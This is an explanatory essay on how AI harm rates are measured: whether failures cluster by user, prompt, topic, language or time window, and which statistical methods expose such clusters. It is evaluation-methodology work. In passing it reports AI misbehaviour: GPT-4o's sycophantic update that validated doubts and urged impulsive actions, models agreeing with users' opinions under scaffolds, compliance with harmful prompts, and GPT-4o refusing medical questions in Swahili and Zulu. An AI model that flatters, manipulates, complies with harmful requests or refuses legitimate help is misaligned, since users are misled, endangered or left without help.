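Some people use ChatGPT far more than others, but at such low rates, uneven use alone explains little of the clustering. According to Harvard University (2025), adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the 2.6 billion daily messages in the study, which excluded minors. Even if 2.6% of users sent 1,000 messages a week each and everyone else sent almost none, with an equal risk per message about 0.24% of users would still have a flagged message, barely less than 0.26%. The risk per message has to differ between users to bring the share down to 0.07%.

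The significance of 3.7 messages a week depends on how many messages a person sends. It would be 14% of the total for someone who sends 26 a week and 1% for someone who sends 370.

#### Emotional reliance and suicide

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the flagged messages were spread evenly across users, 0.77% of users would be flagged. The same calculation gives about 5.1 flagged messages per flagged user. Allowing for rounding, that figure could be between 4.1 and 6.2. This range is narrower than the one for psychosis and mania, so the evidence of clustering is firmer.

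Dividing the suicide figures (0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages) in the same way would give 8.6 messages per user, which is wrong because the two figures use different criteria. OpenAI counted users whose conversations contained explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. A message that hints at suicidal thoughts without any plan would count toward the 0.05%, but its sender might not count toward the 0.15%. The number of users who sent at least one message of the broader kind is unknown but presumably larger, which would make the true ratio smaller.

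The three user figures also can't be added to get the share of users with any of these signs, because some people show more than one, as OpenAI notes. That share is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

#### False alarms

OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test will produce about ten false alarms for every true case.

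False alarms could bias the ratio in either direction. If they occur at random, most will involve a different user each time, and the real signs will be more concentrated than the published figures suggest. But a novelist writing about a character with psychosis might set off the detector twenty times in an evening, which would look like one person in serious trouble.

#### From signs to harmful answers

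Calculating a harm rate would require knowing what share of ChatGPT's answers in these conversations were bad. OpenAI published no such figure for ordinary use. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced by 65% the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in challenging mental-health conversations, but it gave no starting rate.

OpenAI published results from a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, in which an automated grader scored the updated model as 92% compliant. Multiplying the remaining 8% by the 0.01% of messages would not give a harm rate for all messages, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for being likely to produce bad answers. The company warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

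The choice of case also affects how large an improvement appears. Suppose a distressed user gets 20 responses, each with an independent 10% risk of being bad. The chance of at least one bad response is 88%. If the risk per response falls to 3.5%, that chance falls to 51%. A developer could truthfully report this as a 65% reduction in risk per response or a 42% reduction in risk per user.

### Why one response per prompt is not enough

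Real users send many messages, so their records can show clustering. But many safety tests draw only one response to each prompt. As Broadwater points out, the observed failure rate for a prompt is then either 0 or 1, and a model that sometimes fails on a prompt can look the same as one that never does.

Suppose a developer draws 100,000 prompts at random from a very large pool and takes one response to each. The expected number of failures is 100 whether every prompt has a 0.1% risk of failure or 0.1% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. In both situations, each randomly drawn prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, independently of the other draws. The failure count therefore has the same distribution in both, and no statistical test on the counts can distinguish the two situations.

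The variance formula in *Beyond the Singular* (2025) leads to the same conclusion. With $N$ prompts, $k$ responses to each, an average risk $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ in risk between prompts, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{Nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The first part comes from the randomness of responses and the second from the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them prediction variance and data variance. When $k$ is 1, the two $\sigma^2$ terms cancel and leave $(\mu - \mu^2)/N$. This total doesn't depend on how concentrated the risk is, so it can't be used to measure concentration.

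#### Two responses per prompt

A second response breaks the tie. If a prompt has risk $p$ and its responses are independent, both fail with probability $p^2$. The average of $p^2$ over all prompts is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, so it grows with the variance in risk. For 100,000 prompts, the expected counts are:

| Risk across prompts | Failures among first responses | Prompts on which both responses fail |
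|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on every prompt | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10% on 1% of prompts | 100 | 10 |
| Certain failure on 0.1% of prompts | 100 | 100 |

A developer who found even five double failures could confidently rule out an even spread.

For this, the developer only needs to rerun the roughly 100 prompts that failed, not generate another 100,000 responses, because both responses can fail only on a prompt where the first one did. The share that fail again estimates the risk on a typical failing prompt. In the table, this share would be 0.1%, 10% or 100%.

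Two responses per prompt don't reveal the whole distribution of risk, however. Suppose that, out of 100,000 prompts, 0.01% always fail and the rest each have a 0.09% risk. This gives about 100 failures on the first response and ten prompts that fail twice, the same as if 1% of prompts had a 10% risk and the rest had none. A third response would help separate the two cases, because about ten prompts would fail all three times in the first case and one in the second. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead fits a mixture of beta distributions to a few outcomes per prompt, so part of the estimated shape comes from the assumed mixture. Experiments with thousands of responses per prompt can measure small risks more directly.

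#### What repeated sampling has found

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open-weight models and sampled 20 responses per prompt from each model. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, while the rest received the same label all 20 times.

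The 20 responses to each prompt came in four batches of five, each at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed within a batch was 5.1%, 12.7%, 17.2% and 23.6%. If label changes in one batch had been unrelated to those in the others, at least 48% of prompts would have changed label in one or more batches. Only 27.3% changed label anywhere in the 20 responses, so the changes must have occurred largely in the same prompts each time.

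Larsen's results also show two ways the two-response test can mislead. First, at the lowest temperature a model nearly always repeats itself, so a second response adds little and a prompt that fails once will usually fail again. The developer should therefore sample at the settings that users get. Second, the judge can make mistakes. Qwen 2.5 seemed to switch between safe and harmful answers on 81 prompts at the lowest temperature, but for at least nine of them the only cause was the judge's inconsistency. A judge that always mistakes a certain safe answer for a harmful one would instead create double failures that look like a real hot spot.

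The responses also have to be independent. Broadwater warns that shared model state or temporary service faults could link them. Generating the second response on another day would reduce the risk from temporary faults, but the developer would have to make sure the model hadn't changed in between.

### A rule for choosing and stating the case

A case should be the largest unit in which a second failure adds little to the harm of the first. For weapon instructions, a case is one person trying to get them, since a second copy of the same recipe hardly helps that person. For false product descriptions, it is a single response, because each one can mislead different customers. If reviewers can recognise a failure only over a longer period, as when a chatbot reinforces a delusion over several days, the case has to cover at least that period.

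Sometimes no single unit fits well. A second harmful answer to a suicidal user could be as dangerous as the first, but the number of people affected also matters. The developer should then report the share of responses that fail, the share of users who receive at least one failure, and the average number of responses per user. Readers can calculate the number of failures per affected user from these, provided both rates use the same definition of failure.

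Reports also need to state how they define failure. Broadwater compared two models under three definitions, and Google's Gemma model failed 2.5 to 11.4 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, depending on whether only harmful answers counted as failures or also non-refusals and gibberish.

It is best to decide what counts as one case before seeing the results. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. A company free to choose between reporting 0.04% of responses and 1% of users could easily publish the more flattering figure.

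For the scattered failures in the opening example, a full statement could read: "Ten of the week's 25,000 responses failed (0.04%), affecting ten of the 1,000 users (1%). Users received an average of 25 responses each." If a test has no real users, testers can instead report what happened when they repeated the failed prompts: "Of 100,000 prompts, 100 failed on the first response. We ran those 100 again at the same settings, and 62 failed again."

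## Choosing how to divide prompts and users

Moving the boundaries between groups can hide a hot spot even when the groups stay the same size. Take the earlier example again, with 1,000,000 conversations in 1,000 groups of 1,000. All 100 failures come from 1,000 risky conversations, one in ten of which goes wrong. The harm rates of the affected groups depend on where the boundaries put those risky conversations:

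| Where the 1,000 risky conversations fall | Failures per affected group | Harm rate in affected groups | Groups above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| Evenly among 10 groups | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Evenly among 100 groups | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |

The pooled rate is 0.01% in every row, and the number and size of the groups don't change, so the differences between rows come only from the zoning effect. Unlike merging, redrawing boundaries can increase the number of groups whose rate exceeds a limit, as the second row shows.

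A grouping reveals a hot spot only if its boundaries roughly match where the risk changes (that is, if $r$ in the variance formula is high). A developer rarely knows beforehand what the risk varies with.

### Failures that depend on a single number

School mathematics problems make such patterns easy to see, because a researcher can change one detail at a time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used nine problem templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Filling the blanks in every allowed way gave about 100,000 variants of each. In one template, a woman mixes sugar and water in a given ratio, and the model has to work out how much sugar she used.

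They tested three fairly small language models. For each variant, they took a majority vote over several answers and counted a failure if the vote was wrong or tied. In three cases, one value in one blank accounted for more than 80% of a model's failures on a template:

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of variants | Share of failures | Risk relative to other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water | 1 part water | 1 in 15 | 86% | about 86 times |
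| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling balls | 2/7 of one type are blue | 1 in 31 | 82% | about 140 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 35 units of land | 1 in 9 | 81% | about 34 times |

The last column follows from the two before it, since every value was equally common.

The mistakes were ordinary. Qwen converted a cup of water into 16 teaspoons, although the problem called for no conversion. The gpt-oss model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Names, drinks and places made little difference, so a developer who grouped the variants by the woman's name would see similar failure rates in every group. Grouping them by the amount of water would expose the fault.

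Kim and colleagues' counting method made failures look more concentrated than they would be in ordinary use. If a model gets a problem wrong one time in ten, the wrong answer will almost never win a vote among 16 answers. But someone who asks a chatbot that question gets a single answer, so they face the one-in-ten risk. Kim and colleagues found that concentration generally rose with the number of answers per vote, so failures of single responses are probably more spread out.

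The number of separate faults may also be very small. With votes of 16, Qwen failed on about 0.02% of the sugar template's 101,250 variants, or about 20. Each arithmetic problem appears in nine variants that differ only in the name and the drink, so those 20 failures could come from as few as three problems.

Not every template showed strong concentration. Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly the failures were spread over the values of each blank, on a scale from 0 (even) to nearly 1 (almost all at a few values). For the most uneven blank in each template, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.98. The lowest was for Gemini on a problem about popcorn, which it got wrong 2.6% of the time. High scores are weaker evidence of concentration when there are few failures, because 20 failures can't cover 50 possible values and would score at least 0.6 even if they were scattered at random.

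#### Steering the test towards failures

When failures are rare and concentrated, random testing spends most of its effort on prompts that the model handles well. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, one of several ways to estimate rare failures, to learn where the failures were:

1. Draw variants with every value equally likely, and record the failures.
2. Make the values that appear among the failures somewhat more likely in the next draw.
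3. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Mix in a share of purely random draws (10% to 50%), so that no variant becomes almost impossible to draw.
5. Estimate the failure rate, weighting each failure to undo the oversampling.

The last step uses the formula

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in F} \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of draws and $F$ is the set of draws that failed. For the variant in draw $j$, $p_j$ is its probability under even sampling and $q_j$ its probability under the learned sampling. If the method draws a variant ten times as often as even sampling would, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. The result is an estimate for all the variants, including the safe ones.

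The method worked best for Gemini on the fruit-harvest template, where it needed 156 times fewer draws than random sampling for the same precision. No other combination of model and template reduced the number of draws by more than a factor of about 17, and a few barely reduced it.

The estimates were precise enough to distinguish between models that all scored above 99.9%. On a template about sea animals, gpt-oss failed on 0.0254% of variants and Qwen on 0.0614%, 2.4 times the rate. A test with a few hundred problems would almost certainly miss that difference.

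All of these are mathematics errors, and harmful answers may not cluster as tightly. The method also needs a list of blanks to search over, which prompts from real users don't have, and the detail that matters may be one that nobody recorded.

### Differences that nobody recorded

Researchers in medical imaging described this problem before chatbots were common. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called unrecognised subsets within a category "hidden stratification". A model can perform better on some of these subsets than on others.

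One model they examined was used to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They scored it by the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The score was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who were in more danger. The data had labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. A radiologist noticed the pattern while reviewing the model's mistakes.

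A hip-fracture model did even better overall, finding 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type. By these figures, it missed about 12 fractures in total, about seven of which were cervical.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can label likely subgroups in advance, which works only for subgroups they think of. They can read a model's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a rare pattern. Or they can use an algorithm to cluster similar cases, then check whether any cluster has an unusually high error rate. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

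*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clusters built from a network's internal representations may miss a detail that causes failures, because training teaches networks to ignore details irrelevant to the task. Recorded attributes have gaps too, since clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information developers have, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes. A chatbot's logs might likewise show the language and app version but not whether a parent was asking on behalf of a child.

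### Ways to draw the groups

Policy categories, such as violence or self-harm, are an obvious place to start because they match the developer's own rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 28.2% of the 1,001 prompts in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of safety test prompts in Kazakh, but the rate ranged from 5.5% to 53.8% across its 11 categories. Each category had 91 prompts, so the overall rate weights them equally, regardless of how common each is in real use.

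Refusal rates were lowest for prompts about family and pressure at school. Many of these are requests for help, which a model should not refuse. A low refusal rate can therefore be good or bad depending on the category, so a developer who compares categories needs a definition of failure that works in all of them.

Grouping by language can reveal large differences too. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused to answer in 16 of 3,600 responses (0.44%), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. The refusal rate was 1.75% in those two languages together and about 0.07% in the other seven. A refusal may hurt a user with an urgent medical question, even though it isn't a harmful answer.

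A low harm rate in a language can also be misleading. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares harmful requests in languages with more and less training data. Among smaller models, the harm rate was about the same in both groups when the model understood the request (67.9% and 71.0%). When it did not, the rate was 63.8% in the languages with more data and 53.7% in those with less. Some of the apparent safety in languages with less data may therefore come from poor comprehension and could disappear as models improve.

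Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, identify language, culture, specialist field and time as the main dimensions along which models lack knowledge. Prompts and users could be divided along these dimensions too. Their survey is mostly about missing facts, but a model that knows little about a rare disease is presumably more likely to give dangerous advice about it.

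#### Conversation length and other continuous measures

Conversation length has no natural categories, so the developer has to choose cut-offs. Suppose that all failures occur in conversations of more than 50 messages, which make up 1% of the total, and that the harm rate across all conversations is 0.01%. With a cut-off at 50 messages, the harm rate for long conversations would be 1%. If the developer instead set the cut-off at 20 messages, and 10% of conversations were longer than that, the rate for long conversations would be 0.1%.

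A developer who tries many cut-offs and reports the most striking one tends to exaggerate the difference. It's safer to fix the cut-off before seeing the results. For example, *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) splits numerical measures at the median without looking at the errors.

#### Automatic clusters

Clustering can find groups that cross existing categories. *FailureScope* (2026) sorts test tasks into 25 clusters, based mainly on which models fail them. Some clusters contain tasks from several benchmarks, so a separate score for each benchmark would not reveal them. A comparison with 1,000 random shuffles showed that the clusters were unlikely to be due to chance. But they overlapped a good deal, scoring only 0.119 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

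Human reviewers can help define a group without labelling every case. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which errors to show a reviewer, who then said whether they belonged to the same group. On several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, the best algorithms did well with only 2% to 10% of the available labels. People had already defined these groups, so the result doesn't show that the approach would find an entirely unexpected one.

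#### Combining attributes

Sometimes no single attribute isolates the hot spot. In the dose example at the start, suppose the less common language accounts for 2% of conversations and dose questions for 5%. Grouping by language gives a harm rate of 0.5% for that language, and grouping by topic gives 0.2% for dose questions. Only grouping by both shows the 10% rate.

Dividing results by 50 languages and 100 topics makes 5,000 groups, and adding five age bands for users makes 25,000. Most of those groups will be small, and some will have high harm rates by chance.

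### Opposite effects that cancel

A pooled harm rate can dilute failures but can't cancel them, because no group has a negative number of failures. Changes in the harm rate can cancel, so if a new version of a system makes one group safer and another more dangerous, the average change may be close to zero.

Gringras (2026) found a clear case in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six models with and without scaffolds, programs that organise how a model works on a task. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed the 60,112 that remained after exclusions. In one scaffold, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

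One of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The table shows how often each model resisted:

| Model | Without scaffold | With map-reduce | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
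| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the scaffold made no difference. With about 500 questions per model, chance typically moves a score by about three points, so the changes for Opus and Llama are far too large to be noise.

Gringras registered the study's plan in advance but added this test later, after realising that the original questions did not measure sycophancy. An earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a pooled improvement of 2.1 to 2.5 points for the three scaffolds. It included a sixth model, whose sycophancy results Gringras later dropped because they came from the wrong version. The opposite changes for Opus and Llama are the same in both accounts.

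The scores may not reflect how these models treat real users. In a related experiment, models resisted 33.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 53.3% when they answered the same questions in their own words. Map-reduce usually leaves the answer options out of the partial questions, so the difference in format could explain some of the changes.

Effects can also cancel within a group. On a set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed whether the answer was right in 30.9% of cases, but the overall score fell by only 0.8 points.

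Kim and colleagues' mathematics results are another example. With votes of 16, gpt-oss failed on 2.55% of variants of a dice problem and 0.37% of variants of the popcorn problem. Gemini failed on 0.34% and 2.59%, respectively. Both models average 1.46% over the two problems, although each failed about seven times as often as the other on one of them.

### High rates by chance in small groups

Maps of rare diseases show how rates in small groups can mislead. *Pitfalls to avoid*, a chapter on spatial analysis, reports that the US counties with the highest death rates from kidney cancer are often next to those with the lowest. Both are common in the thinly populated middle of the country. If the true rate is 5 deaths per 100,000 people, a county of 1,000 will usually have none. One death raises its rate to 100 per 100,000, which is 20 times the true rate.

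AI harm rates have the same problem. When the 100 failures in the running example fall at random across the 1,000 groups, the average group has 0.1 failures. About five groups still get two or more by chance, and the developer would learn nothing by investigating them.

#### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the group is small. If a group has $n_g$ cases and $k_g$ failures, the adjusted rate is

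$$\tilde r_g = \frac{k_g + mR}{n_g + m}$$

Here $R$ is the pooled rate and $m$ is the weight of the prior, meaning the number of imaginary cases at the pooled rate that the developer adds to each group. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $R = 0.01\%$, each group gains 1,000 cases and 0.1 failures. Two failures in 1,000 then become 2.1 in 2,000, or 0.105% instead of 0.2%:

| Failures in 1,000 conversations | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
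|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.055% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.105% |
| 100 | 10% | 5.005% |

The drawback of shrinkage, shown in the last row, is that it also halves the estimated rate for a group in which one conversation in ten really goes wrong, although 5% would still stand out.

The results depend heavily on $m$. If the groups' true rates follow a beta distribution, setting $m = 1{,}000$ amounts to assuming that those rates have a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points. The empirical Bayes method estimates this spread from the data instead. When the groups differ no more than chance would predict, it moves all their estimated rates very close to the pooled rate.

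Empirical Bayes can fail when one group is an extreme hot spot. If all 100 failures are in one group, the spread between groups is ten times as large, and the same beta model gives an $m$ of only about 9. A group with two failures in a later month would then keep almost its full rate of 0.2%, because the one bad group has inflated the estimated spread used for every group.

When all groups are the same size, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the developer can't use it to decide which of the five lucky groups to ignore. It helps more when sizes differ. A group with one failure in 50 conversations has a raw rate of 2%, but its adjusted rate is about 0.105%, the same as the adjusted rate of a group with two failures in 1,000. On the cancer map, smoothing brought out high rates in Florida, which has an older population. But *Pitfalls to avoid* warns that smoothing only reduces the influence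 of unreliable figures and does not recover the true rates.

### Testing many groupings at once

Scan statistics deal with chance more directly. Epidemiologists use them to look for disease clusters, and researchers have since applied them to the fairness of automated decisions. The method compares two explanations for each candidate group, namely that one failure rate applies everywhere or that the group has its own rate. The test statistic is

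$$T = \frac{L_1}{L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the likelihood of the data under the best single rate, and $L_1$ is the likelihood under the best pair of rates, for whichever group gives the highest value. The analyst then shuffles the outcomes among the cases at random and repeats the whole search, typically 999 times. If only four of the shuffled searches produce a $T$ at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+4)/(1+999) = 0.5\%$. Because each shuffle searches all the groups, the p-value already allows for how many there are.

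In the example with 1,000 groups, shuffled data would have a group with three or more failures about 14% of the time and a group with four or more about 0.4% of the time. Four failures in one group would therefore be good evidence of a hot spot, but two or three would not. If the developer tried 40 unrelated groupings, at least one would have a group with four or more failures by chance about one time in seven, so the shuffles have to cover every grouping the developer tries.

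A scan statistic can also find hot spots that a fixed limit misses. With groups of 100,000, the bad group's rate is 0.1%, below the 0.5% limit. But that group has all 100 failures, when chance would give it about ten, and randomly shuffling the failures among groups would essentially never produce that result.

Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, tested this approach in a simulation of 100,000 people moving around Atlanta. They gave each person a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. In the standard version, the rate of favourable decisions for 400 people who spent time in two particular areas differed by 40 percentage points from everyone else's. They then searched for these people using 40 overlapping grids, with square cells of eight sizes, from 50 to 1,000 metres wide, each placed in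 five positions.

Together, the grids detected unfairness in 99.8% of 1,000 simulated datasets. In those datasets, they found 93% of the affected people on average, but only 19% of the people they flagged were affected. Larger cells generally made a problem easier to detect but harder to locate. When the gap was 20 points instead of 40, the detection rate fell to 45%.

Lettich and colleagues advise starting with all the grids to see whether there is any problem, then using coarse grids to find the general area and finer ones to narrow it down. A developer could do the same with broad and narrow topics. But the simulated gaps were much larger than the difference between harm rates of 0.01% and 0.2%, so the detection rates wouldn't apply to a gap that small.

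The people in this simulation belonged to several places at once, much as a chatbot user may ask about medicine, school and money in the same week. Lettich and colleagues kept up to eight places per person and tested combinations of them. Eight places give 255 combinations, so grouping users by all the topics they discuss would produce a very large number of candidate groups.

Lettich and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate an earlier method of this kind by redrawing the boundaries to merge affected areas with fair ones. A developer could do the same by accident, by preferring the categories that give the tidiest results. Setting the groupings before looking at the failures would prevent this.

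### Checking a hot spot on new data

The simplest way to guard against chance is to look for the same hot spot in new cases. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 new conversations from a group that had two failures. If the group's true failure rate is 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure among them is only about 10%, compared with about 86% if the true rate is 0.2%. The new conversations must use different prompts on the same topic, because rerunning the old prompts would measure the risk of those prompts, not of the group.

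Repantis and colleagues built this check into a procedure called JANUS. They split the test cases in half and search the first half for attributes with unusually different error rates. To judge what counts as unusual, they shuffle the attributes among the cases and see how large the differences get by chance. They report an attribute only if the error rates in the second half differ in the same direction by at least ten percentage points.

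In one experiment, a model answered 160 questions about linked tables, some of which the researchers made harder by requiring more lookups. The difference in error rates between questions with long and short lookup chains was 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second. A drop like this is common when researchers pick out the largest differences, because some are large partly by luck.

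Checking results on the second half also reduced false alarms. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in a benchmark with 41 candidate attributes, so that any pattern was due to chance. At least one attribute passed the first stage 23% of the time, but at least one passed both stages only 8.5% of the time. Using a standard correction for multiple tests, followed by the same check on the second half, lowered the rate to 1.4%.

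The main weakness is that small tests miss real differences. On two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no patterns. But simulations with similar sample sizes showed that it would confirm a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A developer who reports "no hot spots found" should therefore say how large a hot spot the test could have detected.

### Privacy and small groups

A group of real users can be too small to publish results about, even when the statistics are sound. If only three people asked about a rare disease in a particular language in one week, people who know them might guess who they are, and the group's harm rate could reveal something about each of them.

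As a safeguard, a developer can withhold figures for groups below a minimum size. But if it withholds only one group and publishes the total, readers can work out the missing figure by subtraction. If a report gives 100 failures in total and the published groups add up to 97, the missing group must have had three. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold a second group or merge the small one with a neighbouring group.

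A rule that hides every group with fewer than ten failures would hide a group in which five of 50 conversations went wrong, a rate of 10%. Requiring a minimum number of users per group instead protects privacy without hiding groups because they had few failures, although it still hides hot spots that affect very few people.

A developer can search small groups internally and publish the result for a broader one, but the published rate will understate the risk in the hot spot. The developer can also write new test prompts modelled on the hot spot and publish the harm rate on those. Because these prompts contain no users' messages, the group can be as narrow as the problem requires.

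## Choosing the time window

A developer has to choose whether to group results by day, week or quarter, just as it chooses topics. The results depend on how the analyst divides time. This is called the modifiable temporal unit problem, and it works like the modifiable areal unit problem on a map. Merging days into weeks can hide a bad day, and starting the week on a different day can change which week looks worst.

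### A fault that lasts 16 hours

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month, spread evenly at about 1,400 an hour, and a normal harm rate of 0.01%. A faulty update raises the rate to 5% for 16 hours, until the developer removes it. For a window of $H$ hours that contains the whole fault, the harm rate is

$$R_H = 0.01\% + \frac{16}{H}\,(5\% - 0.01\%)$$

The excess over the normal rate shrinks in proportion to the length of the window:

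| Window | Hours | Harm rate | Multiple of the normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 24 | 3.3% | 334 |
| Week | 168 | 0.49% | 49 |
| Quarter | 2,184 | 0.047% | 4.7 |
| Year | 8,760 | 0.019% | 1.9 |

Someone who sees a one-day rate of 3.3% would conclude that something broke and look for whatever changed that day. The weekly rate of 0.49% is also far above normal, but it suggests a moderate problem that lasted all week. It falls just below the 0.5% limit used in the earlier examples, so a developer who relied on that limit would get no warning. A reader could mistake the quarterly rate of 0.047% for the effect of a slightly worse model or a change in what people ask. That rate amounts to one failure in about 2,150 conversations. No user faced that risk at any time, because it was one in 20 during the fault and one in 10,000 outside it.

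About 1,110 conversations fail during the fault and about 300 in the rest of the quarter, so 79% of the failures come from 0.7% of the hours. If the next quarter has no faults, its harm rate will be 0.01%, and the developer could truthfully report a 79% fall without having made the normal service any safer.

Real traffic varies, and the pooled rate weights each hour by its number of conversations. If the fault occurred at night, when traffic was half the average, the quarterly rate would be only about 0.028%, even though people using the chatbot that night would face the same one-in-20 risk.

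### Where one day ends and the next begins

A real fault lasted about as long as the one in this example. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a faulty update to Grok, the chatbot on X, went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, and stayed live for 16 hours. In Pacific time, one of those hours falls on July 7 and 15 fall on July 8. With the invented rates from the example, the harm rate would be 0.22% on the first day and 3.1% on the second. In Coordinated Universal Time, which many computer logs use, all 16 hours fall on July 8, and the rate for that day would be 3.3%.

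The worst case is a fault that midnight splits in half, which gives two days at 1.7% each. If that midnight also separates two weeks, each week has a rate of about 0.25%. A developer can avoid this by using rolling windows, such as 24-hour windows that start every hour, because at least one will contain the whole fault.

Cheng and Adepeju (2014), in *Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection*, distinguish three effects. The aggregation effect comes from moving from finer to coarser time units, like the scale effect on a map. The segmentation effect comes from changing when the units start, like the zoning effect. The boundary effect comes from changing when the whole study period begins or ends.

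They tested all three on 13 months of crime reports from the London borough of Camden, using a scan statistic that searches for clusters in space and time. The 2,160 burglaries gave the least stable results. Daily, weekly and monthly counts each produced one significant cluster, but in a different place. With weekly counts, the scan found a cluster in one area when weeks started on Tuesday or Saturday, and in another when they started on Monday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday. When weeks started on Sunday, no cluster was significant, though one came close (p = 0.056). Dropping the first or last month also left no significant cluster, and dropping both produced a different cluster from the one found over the full period.

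Cheng and Adepeju take the effect of the starting day as evidence of a weekly rhythm in burglary. That seems doubtful, because a week contains all seven days whichever one it starts on. A simpler explanation is that the burglary clusters were weak, so small changes in the counts pushed them above or below the cut-off.

Violent crime gave more stable results. Two of its five clusters appeared under every division of the data, and two others were each missing from only one or two divisions. Across the three types of crime, most of the clusters that appeared under every division had p-values below 0.005, which Cheng and Adepeju propose as a stricter cut-off. Data from one borough are weak evidence for a general threshold, but a developer can easily check whether a bad week still looks bad when the weeks start on a different day.

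### Short-lived faults in real systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- **Thursday, April 24:** the rollout began, and it finished the next day.
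- **Sunday, April 27:** OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) to reduce the damage.
- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode lasted about five days, or 5.5% of a quarter. OpenAI gave no rate for sycophantic answers, but an increase of one percentage point in a harm rate over those five days would have raised the quarterly rate by only about 0.055 points.

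A shorter window alone would not have caught this fault, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and so had no sycophancy rate to track. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

Several faults at once are harder to recognise. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding assistant worse in the spring of 2026. They affected the quality of the work, and Anthropic does not describe them as causing harm:

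| Change | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 days |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | 4 days |

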